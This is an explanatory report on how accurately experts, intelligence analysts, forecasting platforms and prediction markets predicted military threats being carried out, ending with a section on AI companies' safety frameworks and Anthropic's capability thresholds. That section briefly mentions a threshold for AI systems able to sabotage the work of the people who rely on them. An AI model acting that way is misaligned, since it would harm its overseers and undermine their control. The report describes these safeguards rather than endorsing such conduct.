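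Of the 60 regional specialists, 36 (60%) said yes, 12 said no and 12 didn't know. The pollsters' article gives 58% for the other respondents, but the raw counts that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* work out to 55%. If the regional specialists had said yes at the same rate as the other respondents, about three fewer of them would have done so using the 55% figure, or about one fewer using 58%. Specialists in international security did better, with 62% saying yes against 51% of their colleagues.

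These figures look far better than those from 2014, but the question was much easier to get right. Even a limited new offensive in eastern Ukraine, where Russia and its proxies had been fighting since 2014, would have made "yes" correct. Marginal Revolution noted that many people expected an offensive of that size and that the pollsters never asked about a full-scale invasion. Some of the 56% may have thought that very unlikely.

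The scholars also had strong public evidence. On 3 December the Washington Post had reported a US intelligence warning that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. The pollsters found that the scholars' answers varied little over the survey period, despite the diplomacy and troop movements of the following weeks. In late January, YouGov asked more than 4,000 American adults whether Russia would invade; 47% expected it to and 38% were unsure. The comparison is rough because the public answered later than many of the scholars, and after Washington had put troops on high alert, but it gives no sign that the scholars were much more accurate.

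The winter poll does show that scholars could distinguish between two crises. The pollsters asked the other half of their sample a parallel question about China and Taiwan, and only 11% expected China to use force within a year, while 69% did not. China did not attack Taiwan or its forces, even during the exercises it held after Pelosi's visit that August.

### Why a share of respondents is not a probability

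The 56% in the winter poll is the share of scholars who thought new Russian force was more likely than not, so it isn't a forecast of a 56% chance. If every respondent had put the chance at 55%, all of them would have said yes, and at 45% none would have. The "don't know" answers make the poll harder to interpret, because they might come from people who think the chance is close to even or from people who haven't thought about it.

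On 18 June 2025, five days after Israel began bombing Iran, President Trump issued what he called "the ultimate ultimatum", reportedly a demand that Iran dismantle its nuclear programme entirely. TRIP polled scholars from that day until 22 June. *TRIP Snap Poll 23 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) shows that 90% thought Iran would refuse. If it did, 32% thought the United States would use force, 20% thought it would not and 48% didn't know. American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites as the poll was closing.

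Treating the 32% who said yes as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.46, worse than a coin toss. Excluding the "don't know" answers raises the share to 62% and improves the score to 0.14. The scholars gave an actual forecast only on a slightly different question, which asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely US forces were to become directly engaged in the conflict within a year. Their average answer was 54, which scores 0.21.

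Chamberlain found no bluffs among explicit American ultimatums. A forecaster who classed Trump's ultimatum with those threats, and who shared the near-unanimous view that Iran would refuse, should therefore have put the chance of enforcement well above 54 percent.

### What Russia had threatened

The invasion of February 2022 is often described as Putin enforcing his red line on Ukraine. His public statements fit that description poorly.

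On 30 November 2021 Putin told an investment forum that the appearance of strike systems in Ukraine would cross a red line, because missiles there could reach Moscow in seven to ten minutes, or five if they were hypersonic. He said Russia would then have to create something similar, according to TASS's *Putin hopes common sense prevails in the West*. Isachenkov's *Putin says NATO troops in Ukraine would be a 'red line'* (2021), an Associated Press report, described a broader line, covering NATO troops and weapons, and gave the consequence as a strong response.

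In December Moscow demanded a legally binding commitment that NATO would never admit Ukraine and would stop expanding toward Russia's borders. Washington replied that the alliance's open-door policy would not change. On 21 December Putin threatened "military-technical measures" if the West kept up what he called its aggressive stance. He did not specify the measures, and Moscow denied planning to invade, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Warns of 'Military-Technical' Response to Western 'Aggression'* (2021). TASS reported that he also described the Russian proposals as "not an ultimatum" but said Russia had nowhere to retreat.

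If the November statement is the red line, NATO did not cross it, because it had not put strike missiles in Ukraine. The announced consequence was new weapons, so someone who took Putin literally would have expected a missile deployment. The December threat fits the invasion only because "military-technical measures" could mean almost anything. But with more than 100,000 troops near the border, the implied threat of force was clear enough, and Russia used force after its demand was refused. The invasion is therefore best treated as an implied compellent threat that Russia carried out, and should not be counted as enforcement of a declared red line. Forecasts of the invasion test how well observers judged Putin's willingness to use force, not how well they judged the credibility of a stated consequence.

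### Why so many experts expected no invasion

In most published commentary that winter, experts called an all-out invasion improbable. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed mostly English-language forecasts made by scholars, military analysts and Russia specialists from late 2021 up to the invasion. The prevailing view is consistent with the TRIP poll, since a person could expect a limited attack but not a march on Kyiv. Driedger and Polianskii looked for the most prominent views rather than taking a systematic sample, and they admit that they had also thought a full-scale invasion unlikely.

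The usual argument was that Putin would not invade because he could see that Russia would face a long fight, a hostile population, isolation and severe sanctions, which would weaken the regime at home. A report for the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, listed the risks and forecast that he was "very unlikely to launch an invasion". The head of a Ukrainian research centre at the Russian Academy of Sciences thought an invasion would turn Ukraine into another Afghanistan. Other scholars argued from public opinion. Good Authority's *Russia may be about to invade Ukraine. Russians don't want it to* reported a December survey of 3,245 Russians in which only 8% wanted to send forces to fight the Ukrainian government.

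The experts were mostly right about the costs. What they got wrong was how Putin weighed them. Driedger and Polianskii identify two mistakes.

The first mistake was to underrate how much risk the regime would accept. In earlier work, Driedger found that the Kremlin had taken steadily larger risks in its offensive operations, from Georgia in 2008 through Crimea and eastern Ukraine to the 2022 invasion. But nobody had measured this trend before 2022, and several studies had stressed Russia's caution, such as its use of deniable forces to limit a foreign backlash.

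The second was to assume that the regime was well informed. Defectors have since described officials who told the leadership what it wanted to hear. American intelligence chiefs have said that Putin doubted the West would react forcefully, given high winter energy prices and political change in France and Germany. Russia also left large reserves in Western institutions, which Western governments froze after the invasion. It would presumably have moved the money if it had expected the sanctions.

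An analyst who knows how a leader values each outcome can still mispredict his decision by using their own estimate of the odds instead of his. Suppose a leader values a quick victory with mild sanctions at 10, a long war with severe sanctions at −20, and staying out at 0. An analyst who puts the chance of a quick victory at 50% calculates that invading is worth −5 on average, and predicts peace. If the leader's advisers have persuaded him that the chance is 80%, he expects to gain 4 and invades. If he likes gambles, he may invade even at 60%, when the average result is −2.

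Some forecasters recognised that Putin might see the consequences differently than they did. The political scientist Henry Hale argued that an invasion might not happen if Putin understood the likely domestic effects, "as one hopes he does". Even the Institute for the Study of War advised readers in its report to look for evidence that Putin's calculations had changed. Driedger and Polianskii judge that the best forecasts considered several causes at once and stated their assumptions, but they did not score the forecasts.

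Their diagnosis was also made in hindsight. If Putin had pulled his troops back, the same analysts would now be praised for seeing that he weighed the consequences. A scored prediction of Russia's next decision, based on the risk-acceptance trend, would be stronger evidence.

### The warnings from Washington and London

American and British officials correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and described Russian plans in public for months. In November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow to warn against an attack and, by his own account, came away more worried. On 22 February 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, that the invasion was coming within days. Borrell later said that the Europeans had not believed it. *How Did Everybody Get The Ukraine Invasion Predictions So Wrong?* (Eckel, 2023) quotes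 the intelligence scholar Philip Davies, who judged the American warnings accurate to within seven to ten days.

The two governments had more information than outside experts, but the troop build-up was visible to everyone. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London, said that nobody disputed what Russia had on the border, only whether Putin would use it. Freedman had come to think war increasingly possible, but it seemed "such a self-evidently stupid move" that he assumed Putin had better options. His account of his error matches the pattern that Driedger and Polianskii describe. But Samuel Charap of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, who was also outside government, had expected the attack since the autumn, according to Marginal Revolution.

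It is less clear whether this success shows that intelligence agencies predict well in general. They did not foresee Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and a success that relied on unusually good access to an opponent's plans may not carry over to cases without it. In August 2013 even Obama's secretary of state did not know that the president would hold back from striking Syria.

The same governments and most analysts were badly wrong about the fighting, expecting Kyiv to fall within days. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for CSIS, O'Brien says the experts' certainty was as remarkable as their error, and argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances had limited the military aid it received before the war. The mistake makes the failure to predict the invasion harder to excuse, because analysts who expected a quick Russian victory had less reason to think Putin would be deterred. Their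 forecasts that he would not invade relied on the harm Russia would suffer from sanctions and occupation, which came later and was easier for him to discount.

### Experts and novices on the same conflicts

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether expertise helps by giving people descriptions of real conflicts and asking them to choose which decision the parties would make. Their 2007 study in *The Ombudsman* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by undergraduate novices on eight conflicts. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, said in its release *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* that one was a disguised version of a border dispute between Iraq and Syria in the 1970s and another was a dispute between football players and management that was still going on. The experts were right 32% of the time and the undergraduates 29%. Guessing would have been right 28% of the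 time.

With 106 forecasts, luck could easily move the score by four points, so the experiment gives no evidence that the experts beat guessing. But disguising the cases kept regional specialists from using much of what they know, such as the personalities involved and the history between the parties. The result is better evidence of general skill at reading conflicts than of how well a Russia scholar can predict Russia's actions.

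Method made more difference than expertise. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, game theorists and experts using no formal method were right about one time in three. Accuracy rose to 45% with structured analogies, in which experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar they are and forecast from how they ended. It reached 62% with simulated interaction, in which people act out the parties' roles and the outcome of the role-play becomes the forecast. Asking people only to imagine themselves in each role did not work. In a follow-up experiment, novices who did this scored 33% and experts 31%, according to Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*. This is probably because one person imagining both sides still supplies all the reasoning, whereas role-players can surprise each other.

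The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger study, in which hundreds of political experts made thousands of forecasts over many years. The experts did better than undergraduates, but even the best of them did worse than statistical models. Experience did not improve their accuracy, and they were overconfident. Koehler's *Comment*, a response to Green and Armstrong, notes Tetlock's suggestion that attentive readers of the New York Times could do about as well. Tetlock found that "foxes", who drew on many ideas and adjusted them, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big theory to everything. Driedger and Polianskii see the same division in the forecasts of 2022.

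### Scoring intelligence forecasts

A small Canadian unit has the best record. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that its 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for senior officials between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in internal drafts, on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but left these numbers out of the finished reports. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

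If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction that the event would occur, 94% of the forecasts were right. Their Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.074, more than two thirds lower than the 0.240 from always forecasting the base rate. Senior analysts distinguished events from non-events better than junior analysts did. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best group in Tetlock's study.

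The analysts were too cautious. Events they gave a 75% chance generally happened more often than that, and the correction that fitted best changed 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. They were more cautious on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that these analysts did so much better than Tetlock's experts because they were accountable. They had to defend each judgement to managers and sceptical readers, and colleagues reviewed it before it went out. Another likely reason is that the analysts mostly chose what to forecast, so they could leave out events that seemed too close to call, whereas Tetlock's experts had to answer the questions put to them. Few of the Canadian forecasts fell between 40% and 60%. One published example gives a 10%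 chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. A forecast that war is unlikely would be right nearly every time for nearly every pair of countries.

The study excluded unconditional forecasts that had no number, about 16% of the total, and about 20% of those with numbers because their outcomes were ambiguous. Adding either group back, with the missing values set to the midpoint, worsened the Brier score only to between 0.09 and 0.10. The study also left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. This gap is more serious for red lines, because a forecast of whether a government will strike if its line is crossed is conditional.

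A second study gives some support to the first. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts were again very well calibrated, and the analysts were again underconfident. According to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they can't say whether they do as well.

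Translating between words and numbers also introduces error. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the odds of success at around 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. When American researchers later compared intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, they had to ask readers what probability each report implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, a commentary on that work, objects that the readers' answers closely followed their own opinions.

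### Which way the errors run

The TRIP polls contain five yes-or-no questions on whether a state would use force, and all five now have answers.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian intervention in Ukraine, 2014 | 14% | 57% | 29% | Force |
| US force if Syria missed its deadline, 2014 | 4% | 88% | 8% | No force |
| New Russian force in Ukraine, 2021–22 | 56% | 20% | 24% | Force |
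| Chinese force against Taiwan, 2021–22 | 11% | 69% | 21% | No force |
| US force if Iran refused, 2025 | 32% | 20% | 48% | Force |

More scholars chose the right answer than the wrong one on four of the five questions, but they did much better when no force was used. Among those who answered yes or no, 96% and 87% were right in the two cases without force, compared with 20%, 74% and 62% in the three with it. Five questions are too few to measure how strongly scholars lean toward predicting no force, and some of that lean is sensible because most crises end without an attack.

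Observers also do not always underestimate the chance of force. In August 2013 commentators wrongly expected an American strike on Syria, partly because they thought that backing down would hurt Obama too much, just as analysts in 2022 thought that invading would hurt Putin too much. In both cases observers assumed that the leader shared their view of which harm was greatest. That mistake can make an estimate of the chance of force too high or too low, so adding a fixed number of points to every estimate would not correct it.

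Errors of confidence are easier to correct because they run in a known direction for each kind of forecaster. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, so a forecaster who relies on an academic commentator should move the estimate partway toward the base rate. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, so their estimates should move away from 50%. If an agency has never scored its forecasts, nobody knows which adjustment to make.

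## How accurate have forecasting crowds and prediction markets been?

Forecasting crowds and traders have predicted fairly well whether a threatened attack would come, but poorly when. Unlike most scholars and intelligence agencies, they publish daily probabilities, so anyone can check their accuracy.

### How many estimates become one number

Users of a forecasting platform enter probabilities, which they can change at any time, and the platform pools them. The simplest method takes the median, the estimate with as many forecasters above it as below it. Other methods give more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. On 18 February 2022, six days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the median estimate of more than 900 forecasters on the platform Metaculus was a 79% chance of an invasion that year, while the weighted figure was 65%. Weighting by track record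 usually helps, but that week it made the forecast worse.

A prediction market combines traders' estimates through trade. On Polymarket, a trader can always exchange one dollar's worth of digital currency for a "Yes" share and a "No" share in the same question. Once the outcome is known, the winning share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing. Someone who thinks a strike is 40% likely will therefore buy Yes shares below 40 cents and sell them above that price. Observers read the market price as the probability of the event.

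This reading is approximate because traders may mind risk and could earn interest elsewhere while their money is tied up. Abhijnan Rej, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that a price is not the average of traders' beliefs, and that nobody can tell whether a given trader bought because of secret information or a social media rumour. An intelligence analyst, by contrast, has to explain an estimate and say how good the evidence is.

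### Metaculus and the invasion of Ukraine

Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the history of the community's forecast on whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. The table adds each forecast's Brier score, given that Russia did invade.

| Date | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
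| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

The forecast passed 50% five weeks before the invasion, when most published commentary still called an all-out attack improbable. It looks less accurate when scored on every day. If it rose in a straight line between these dates, its average score from 12 December to the invasion was about 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout. Half of those days came before 18 January, around when the forecast passed 50%. It is hard to say whether the crowd was more accurate than the scholars polled that winter, because the share of them who expected force is not a probability.

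Like the scholars' question, this one did not require a march on the capital. Metaculus asked separately whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, and the forecast was still 8% on 11 February. Dividing that by the 65% forecast for an invasion a day later implies that forecasters saw only about a 12% chance of troops reaching Kyiv if Russia invaded. This estimate is rough because different people may have answered the two questions. Russian troops entered the city's outskirts within days of the invasion, so the 8% forecast has a Brier score of 0.85. The crowd had come to expect an attack, but like Saddam Hussein in 2003, it underestimated the scale.

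The forecasters mostly relied on visible preparations. In mid-February 2022 they pointed to reports that Russia had more than 60% of its ground combat power near the border, that units had moved into attack positions and that dozens of countries had told their citizens to leave Ukraine. As evidence against an invasion, they noted that Russia claimed to be withdrawing troops and that China had not evacuated its embassy. Relying on visible preparations can also produce confident mistakes, because American preparations against Syria were visible in August 2013 and no strike followed.

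### Forecasts of nuclear use

After the invasion, Metaculus recruited 13 experienced forecasters to estimate the risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in 2022. Most had scores in the platform's top 2%. They forecast in private and met twice by video to compare their reasoning. Metaculus published their median estimates as of 24 March 2022:

| Event before 2023 | Median forecast | Did it happen? |
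|---|---|---|
| US and Russia (or their allies) hit each other with at least 100 warheads each | 0.35% | No |
| A nuclear weapon explodes in Ukraine | 1% or less | No |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia | 2% | No |
| Russia explodes any nuclear weapon, including in a test | 11% | No |
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 35% | No |

(The report's opening summary gives lower figures for the last two, 7% and 30%.)

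The year without a detonation in Ukraine is weak evidence of whether these numbers were right. A forecaster who had put the chance of a detonation at 10% would score 0.01, and one who had said 1% would score 0.0001, both almost perfect. A year without a detonation was 99% likely if the risk was 1% and 90% likely if it was 10%, a ratio of only 1.1. If the annual risk were 10%, the chance of no detonation would fall below 5% only after 29 comparable years. The outcome does count against forecasts that nuclear use was more likely than not.

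The platform also accepted no answer below 1% on any question except the first, so a forecaster who believed the risk was one in a thousand gave the same answer as one who believed it was one in a hundred. That difference matters to anyone deciding how much risk to run over Ukraine.

These forecasts were also unconditional, meaning they estimated the overall chance of nuclear use rather than the chance if NATO crossed a red line. The forecasters thought that Russia would probably use nuclear weapons if NATO invaded, because Russia's conventional forces were much weaker than NATO's, but they did not expect NATO forces to enter Russian territory. Their low estimate of nuclear use therefore does not support the claim that Putin's nuclear threats were bluffs, since it is compatible with a firm Russian red line that they expected NATO to respect.

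The Belarus forecast was right about the move but early. In June 2023 Putin said that the first warheads had arrived there.

### The Iran markets of 2026

The United States threatened Iran over two matters in early 2026. In January, as Iranian security forces violently suppressed anti-government protests, President Trump threatened to intervene if they killed protesters. On 21 February the White House gave Iran 15 days to reach a nuclear agreement or face possible strikes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). By then the United States was carrying out its largest military build-up in the region since 2003.

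Polymarket asked whether the US would strike Iran by each of 63 different deadlines between 11 January and 31 December. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of all the platform's trades up to September 2026, calls such a set a deadline ladder. A strike by February is also a strike by December, so the price should rise or stay the same as the deadline moves later.

Traders had already raised their estimates in early January, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The price of a contract on a strike on Iran by 31 January rose from 10% to 18% in a day (Verma, 2026, *Trump’s Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran*). The price reached 78% on 14 January, around the time that Trump urged Iranians to keep protesting. No strike came that month, although Iranian forces had killed protesters.

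The table shows some of the prices that followed, with the score each would earn as a forecast.

| Strike by | Price | Date of price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 78% | 14 January | No | 0.61 |
| 28 February | about 60% | 30 January | Yes | 0.16 |
| 28 February | 20% | 21 February | Yes | 0.64 |
| 31 March | 63% | 21 February | Yes | 0.14 |
| 31 December | 75% | 21 February | Yes | 0.06 |
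| 27 February | 13% | 23 February | No | 0.02 |
| 28 February | 7% | 27 February | Yes | 0.86 |

American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February, two days after the date set for a new round of nuclear talks in Geneva. On 21 February traders had correctly thought a strike that year likely, but someone who looked only at the contract for 28 February would have concluded that they thought it unlikely. The contract for 27 February, which expired one day before the attack, received an excellent accuracy score.

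The low price for 28 February partly reflected a sensible reading of Washington's ultimatum, which gave Iran 15 days from 21 February, until 8 March. If the chance of a strike was the same on each day between 28 February and 31 March, the prices of 21 February implied about a 34% chance of a strike before the deadline. Trump attacked on 28 February, eight days early. Because Iran had not yet missed the deadline, a strictly worded question about whether the United States would strike after a missed deadline would have been void. The strike is better counted as a threat that Trump carried out early.

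These contracts paid out on any American strike, whatever Iran had done, so their prices reflected the chance that Iran would give in as well as the credibility of the ultimatum. Suppose traders saw a 20% chance of an agreement that would prevent a strike. The price of 75% for a strike by the end of the year would then imply a 94% chance of one if Iran refused (0.75 ÷ 0.80). If they saw only a 5% chance of an agreement, the same price would imply 79%. To learn what traders thought of Trump's resolve, an observer would have needed a second contract on whether Iran would agree.

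### Whether an event happens, and when

Iran was typical of unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket. Fan and colleagues identified 208 such events that Polymarket had listed and that happened, and dated each by its first public report. One day before that report, the price was at least 50% for only 56% of the events that were already trading. A week before, the share was 43%. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the share was 100% one day ahead.

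A day ahead, the median price was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, 76% for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32% for military strikes and ceasefires. Governments usually announce summits and often signal sanctions in advance, whereas attackers benefit from surprise. Prices are therefore likely to give more warning when the declared consequence is a sanction than when it is an air strike.

Low prices before events that happened don't prove that traders made mistakes, but they do show why a market's headline accuracy can mislead. Polymarket has reported that its prices a month before settlement were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of cases. But about 74% of its settled yes-or-no questions ended in No, so someone who always answered No would have been right about three times in four without knowing anything about the events.

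Fan and colleagues also measured separately how well prices predicted whether an event would happen and when. For "whether", they compared each ladder with the base rate for questions of similar length. For "when", they compared it with a forecast that kept the market's total probability but spread it evenly over the remaining days. Prices had 28% less error than the base-rate forecast but only 9% less than the evenly spread one, and the 9% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. About one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, and nearly all of that timing information appeared once traders already thought the event more likely than not.

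The dates implied by market prices were often far off. One day before an event, the earliest deadline priced at 50% or more was typically 18 days after the event. Traders also expected some events too early, as with Iran in January.

Forecasts of whether an event would happen within seven days had a Brier score of 0.033 (lower is better) when based on the whole ladder of contract prices, against 0.062 when based only on the price of the nearest suitable contract. But an event followed within seven days of only 3.9% of the days studied, so a forecaster who always said 3.9% would have scored about 0.038, better than the single price and only slightly worse than the whole ladder. Prices still helped distinguish likelier days from less likely ones, but when warnings based on the ladder caught half of the events, about three in four warnings were false alarms.

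### Inside information

Some traders seemed to know the date of the attack on Iran in advance. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that six newly created accounts earned about $1.2 million on the contract for 28 February. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was 17%, and made about $553,000. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) also describes a spike in bets on war an hour before the strikes.

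The American strike on Iran in June 2025, which followed Trump's "ultimate ultimatum", shows a similar pattern. Polymarket had listed contracts for individual days. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted 19 large bets at low prices on the contracts that paid out, most of them in the hours before the attack. Eight accounts made $1.8 million from them. Across the platform, 14% of large bets on outcomes priced at 35% or less succeeded, compared with 52% in military markets.

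These figures suggest insider trading but do not prove it. Long shots also win often when the public has misjudged the odds, and Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they cannot see what a trader knew or whether a bet offset a loss elsewhere. Criminal cases give firmer evidence of insider trading. In April 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of a Special Forces soldier who had helped plan the raid on Maduro. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that he made about $409,881 betting on the raid. Israeli authorities have indicted a civilian and a reservist for allegedly betting with classified wartime information.

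In theory, insiders make prices more accurate because their purchases push the price towards the truth, but the improvement comes too late for most readers. The contract for 28 February was still at 17% little more than an hour before the news. Fan and colleagues tested whether recent buying by new accounts, very large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing helped to predict an event within days, and found that it did not improve on the forecast given by the current price. Other traders may be quicker to use such signals. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) describes research suggesting that bots and professional traders can copy suspected insiders. An adversary could presumably watch the same public ledger.

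Heavy trading does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Traders bet $425.4 million on geopolitical questions in the week of the strikes, up from $163.9 million the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026). Some of the trading on Polymarket is also artificial. In the markets that Fan and colleagues studied, 13.8% of the shares traded came from apparent wash trades, in which linked accounts trade with each other without really changing anyone's position.

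Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to the event. Rej describes a contract on the Second Coming of Christ whose price jumped in February 2026 because another market had opened where traders could bet on which way that price would move. Threats create a subtler problem. When a government moves ships and issues warnings to frighten an opponent, traders raise the price in response, so an observer who treats the price as independent confirmation of the threat counts the same evidence twice.

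### Settlement and wording

On Polymarket, a participant proposes a ruling on whether the event took place, anyone may dispute it within a set period, and holders of a digital token called UMA settle disputes by vote. Traders are therefore partly betting on how the voters will read the contract.

In April 2026, bets worth more than $170 million on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran led to a dispute over settlement, as Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported. Doubts about settlement also affected the price of another Iran contract, which had a deadline of 30 April. Traders were unsure whether an operation involving an American F-15E fighter met the contract's criteria, and the price moved decisively towards No. The contract finally settled as Yes, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage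 on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026). The price therefore reflected traders' guesses about the ruling rather than the probability of the military event.

Precise wording reduces disputes but can make a contract a poor measure of enforcement. According to rules reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks these markets, one contract on an American strike against Iran counted bombs, drones and missiles launched by US forces that hit Iranian soil or an Iranian embassy or consulate. It excluded missiles that Iran intercepted, naval shelling, cyberattacks and ground incursions. If Trump had enforced his ultimatum by sending commandos to destroy a nuclear site, the contract would have settled as No. Of 11 contracts related to the Maduro raid, seven settled as Yes. The other four settled as No because a deadline had passed or the raid failed a strict criterion.

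It is unclear how common such problems are. When Fan and colleagues applied the contracts' rules to the first public reports of events, they reached the platform's own result in 98% of the markets. But they had left out ambiguous questions and selected only those that a single news report could settle. Many questions about red lines would be ambiguous, since declarers prefer to keep the consequences vague.

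### Calibration in tournaments and markets

In the third year of the forecasting contest that the US intelligence community funded, organisers ran a direct test of markets against plain questioning. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market on 113 geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a given date. Before placing an order, each trader also had to state a probability. The same people, with the same information, thus produced both a price and a set of forecasts. On the scale used here, the scores were:

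| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average weighted towards recent and accurate forecasters, then moved away from 50% | 0.105 |

The difference in accuracy between the market price and the weighted average of traders' stated beliefs could easily be due to chance. But the midpoint of the two was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the stated beliefs contained information that the price did not reflect.

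The final adjustment in the table corrects the average forecast by moving it towards 0% or 100%. Each forecaster knows only some of the evidence, so an average of many cautious estimates is more cautious than the combined evidence justifies. The same adjustment did not improve the market prices, which suggests that trading had already corrected some of the excess caution.

Prices on real-money markets may still need some correction. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which used data from Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, found that prices on political questions are often too close to 50%, as the Canadian analysts' forecasts were. Elections, which have fixed dates and plenty of polls, account for more than half of the money bet on politics on Polymarket, so it would be rash to apply the same correction to a price on whether a president will carry out a threat.

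No forecasting contest appears to have published scores for a set of questions about threats or ultimatums. The question list published by Moore and colleagues comes closest. It includes one question on whether Iran would carry out its threat to blockade the Strait of Hormuz, three on whether foreign forces would attack or enter Iran, and one from March 2014 on whether Russian forces would enter Kharkiv or Donetsk in the following weeks. All five stayed open until their deadlines and resolved as No. A forecaster who answered 2% to each would have earned a nearly perfect score of 0.0004 without being able to tell a firm threat from a bluff.

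## What have AI companies done on reaching their own safety thresholds?

When their models have approached dangerous abilities, AI companies have mostly added the safeguards they promised, at least where those safeguards were nearly ready. Their harder promise, to stop work until a model could be made safe, has never been tested. Anthropic made that promise most plainly, but dropped it in February 2026. In November it announced that it had reached a threshold much like one the promise had covered.

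### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, tests its models for them, and commits in advance to what it will do if a model has one. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. They describe the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release.

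Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four capability thresholds. A model meets the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage the work of people who rely on them, especially inside AI companies. The fourth covers systems that could automate or greatly speed up research, including AI research.

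The safeguards are mainly meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Measures against misuse include filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filter.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. The assessment needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals would pose anyway. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting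 the trust.

An AI company writes its own red lines, controls whether it crosses them and decides whether it has, whereas a government that draws a red line for a rival does not control whether the rival crosses it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post, doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a meaningful check.

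Since January 2026, California law has put some outside pressure on large developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise in its better-known safety policy does not necessarily violate the law.

### Audits of what companies promised governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

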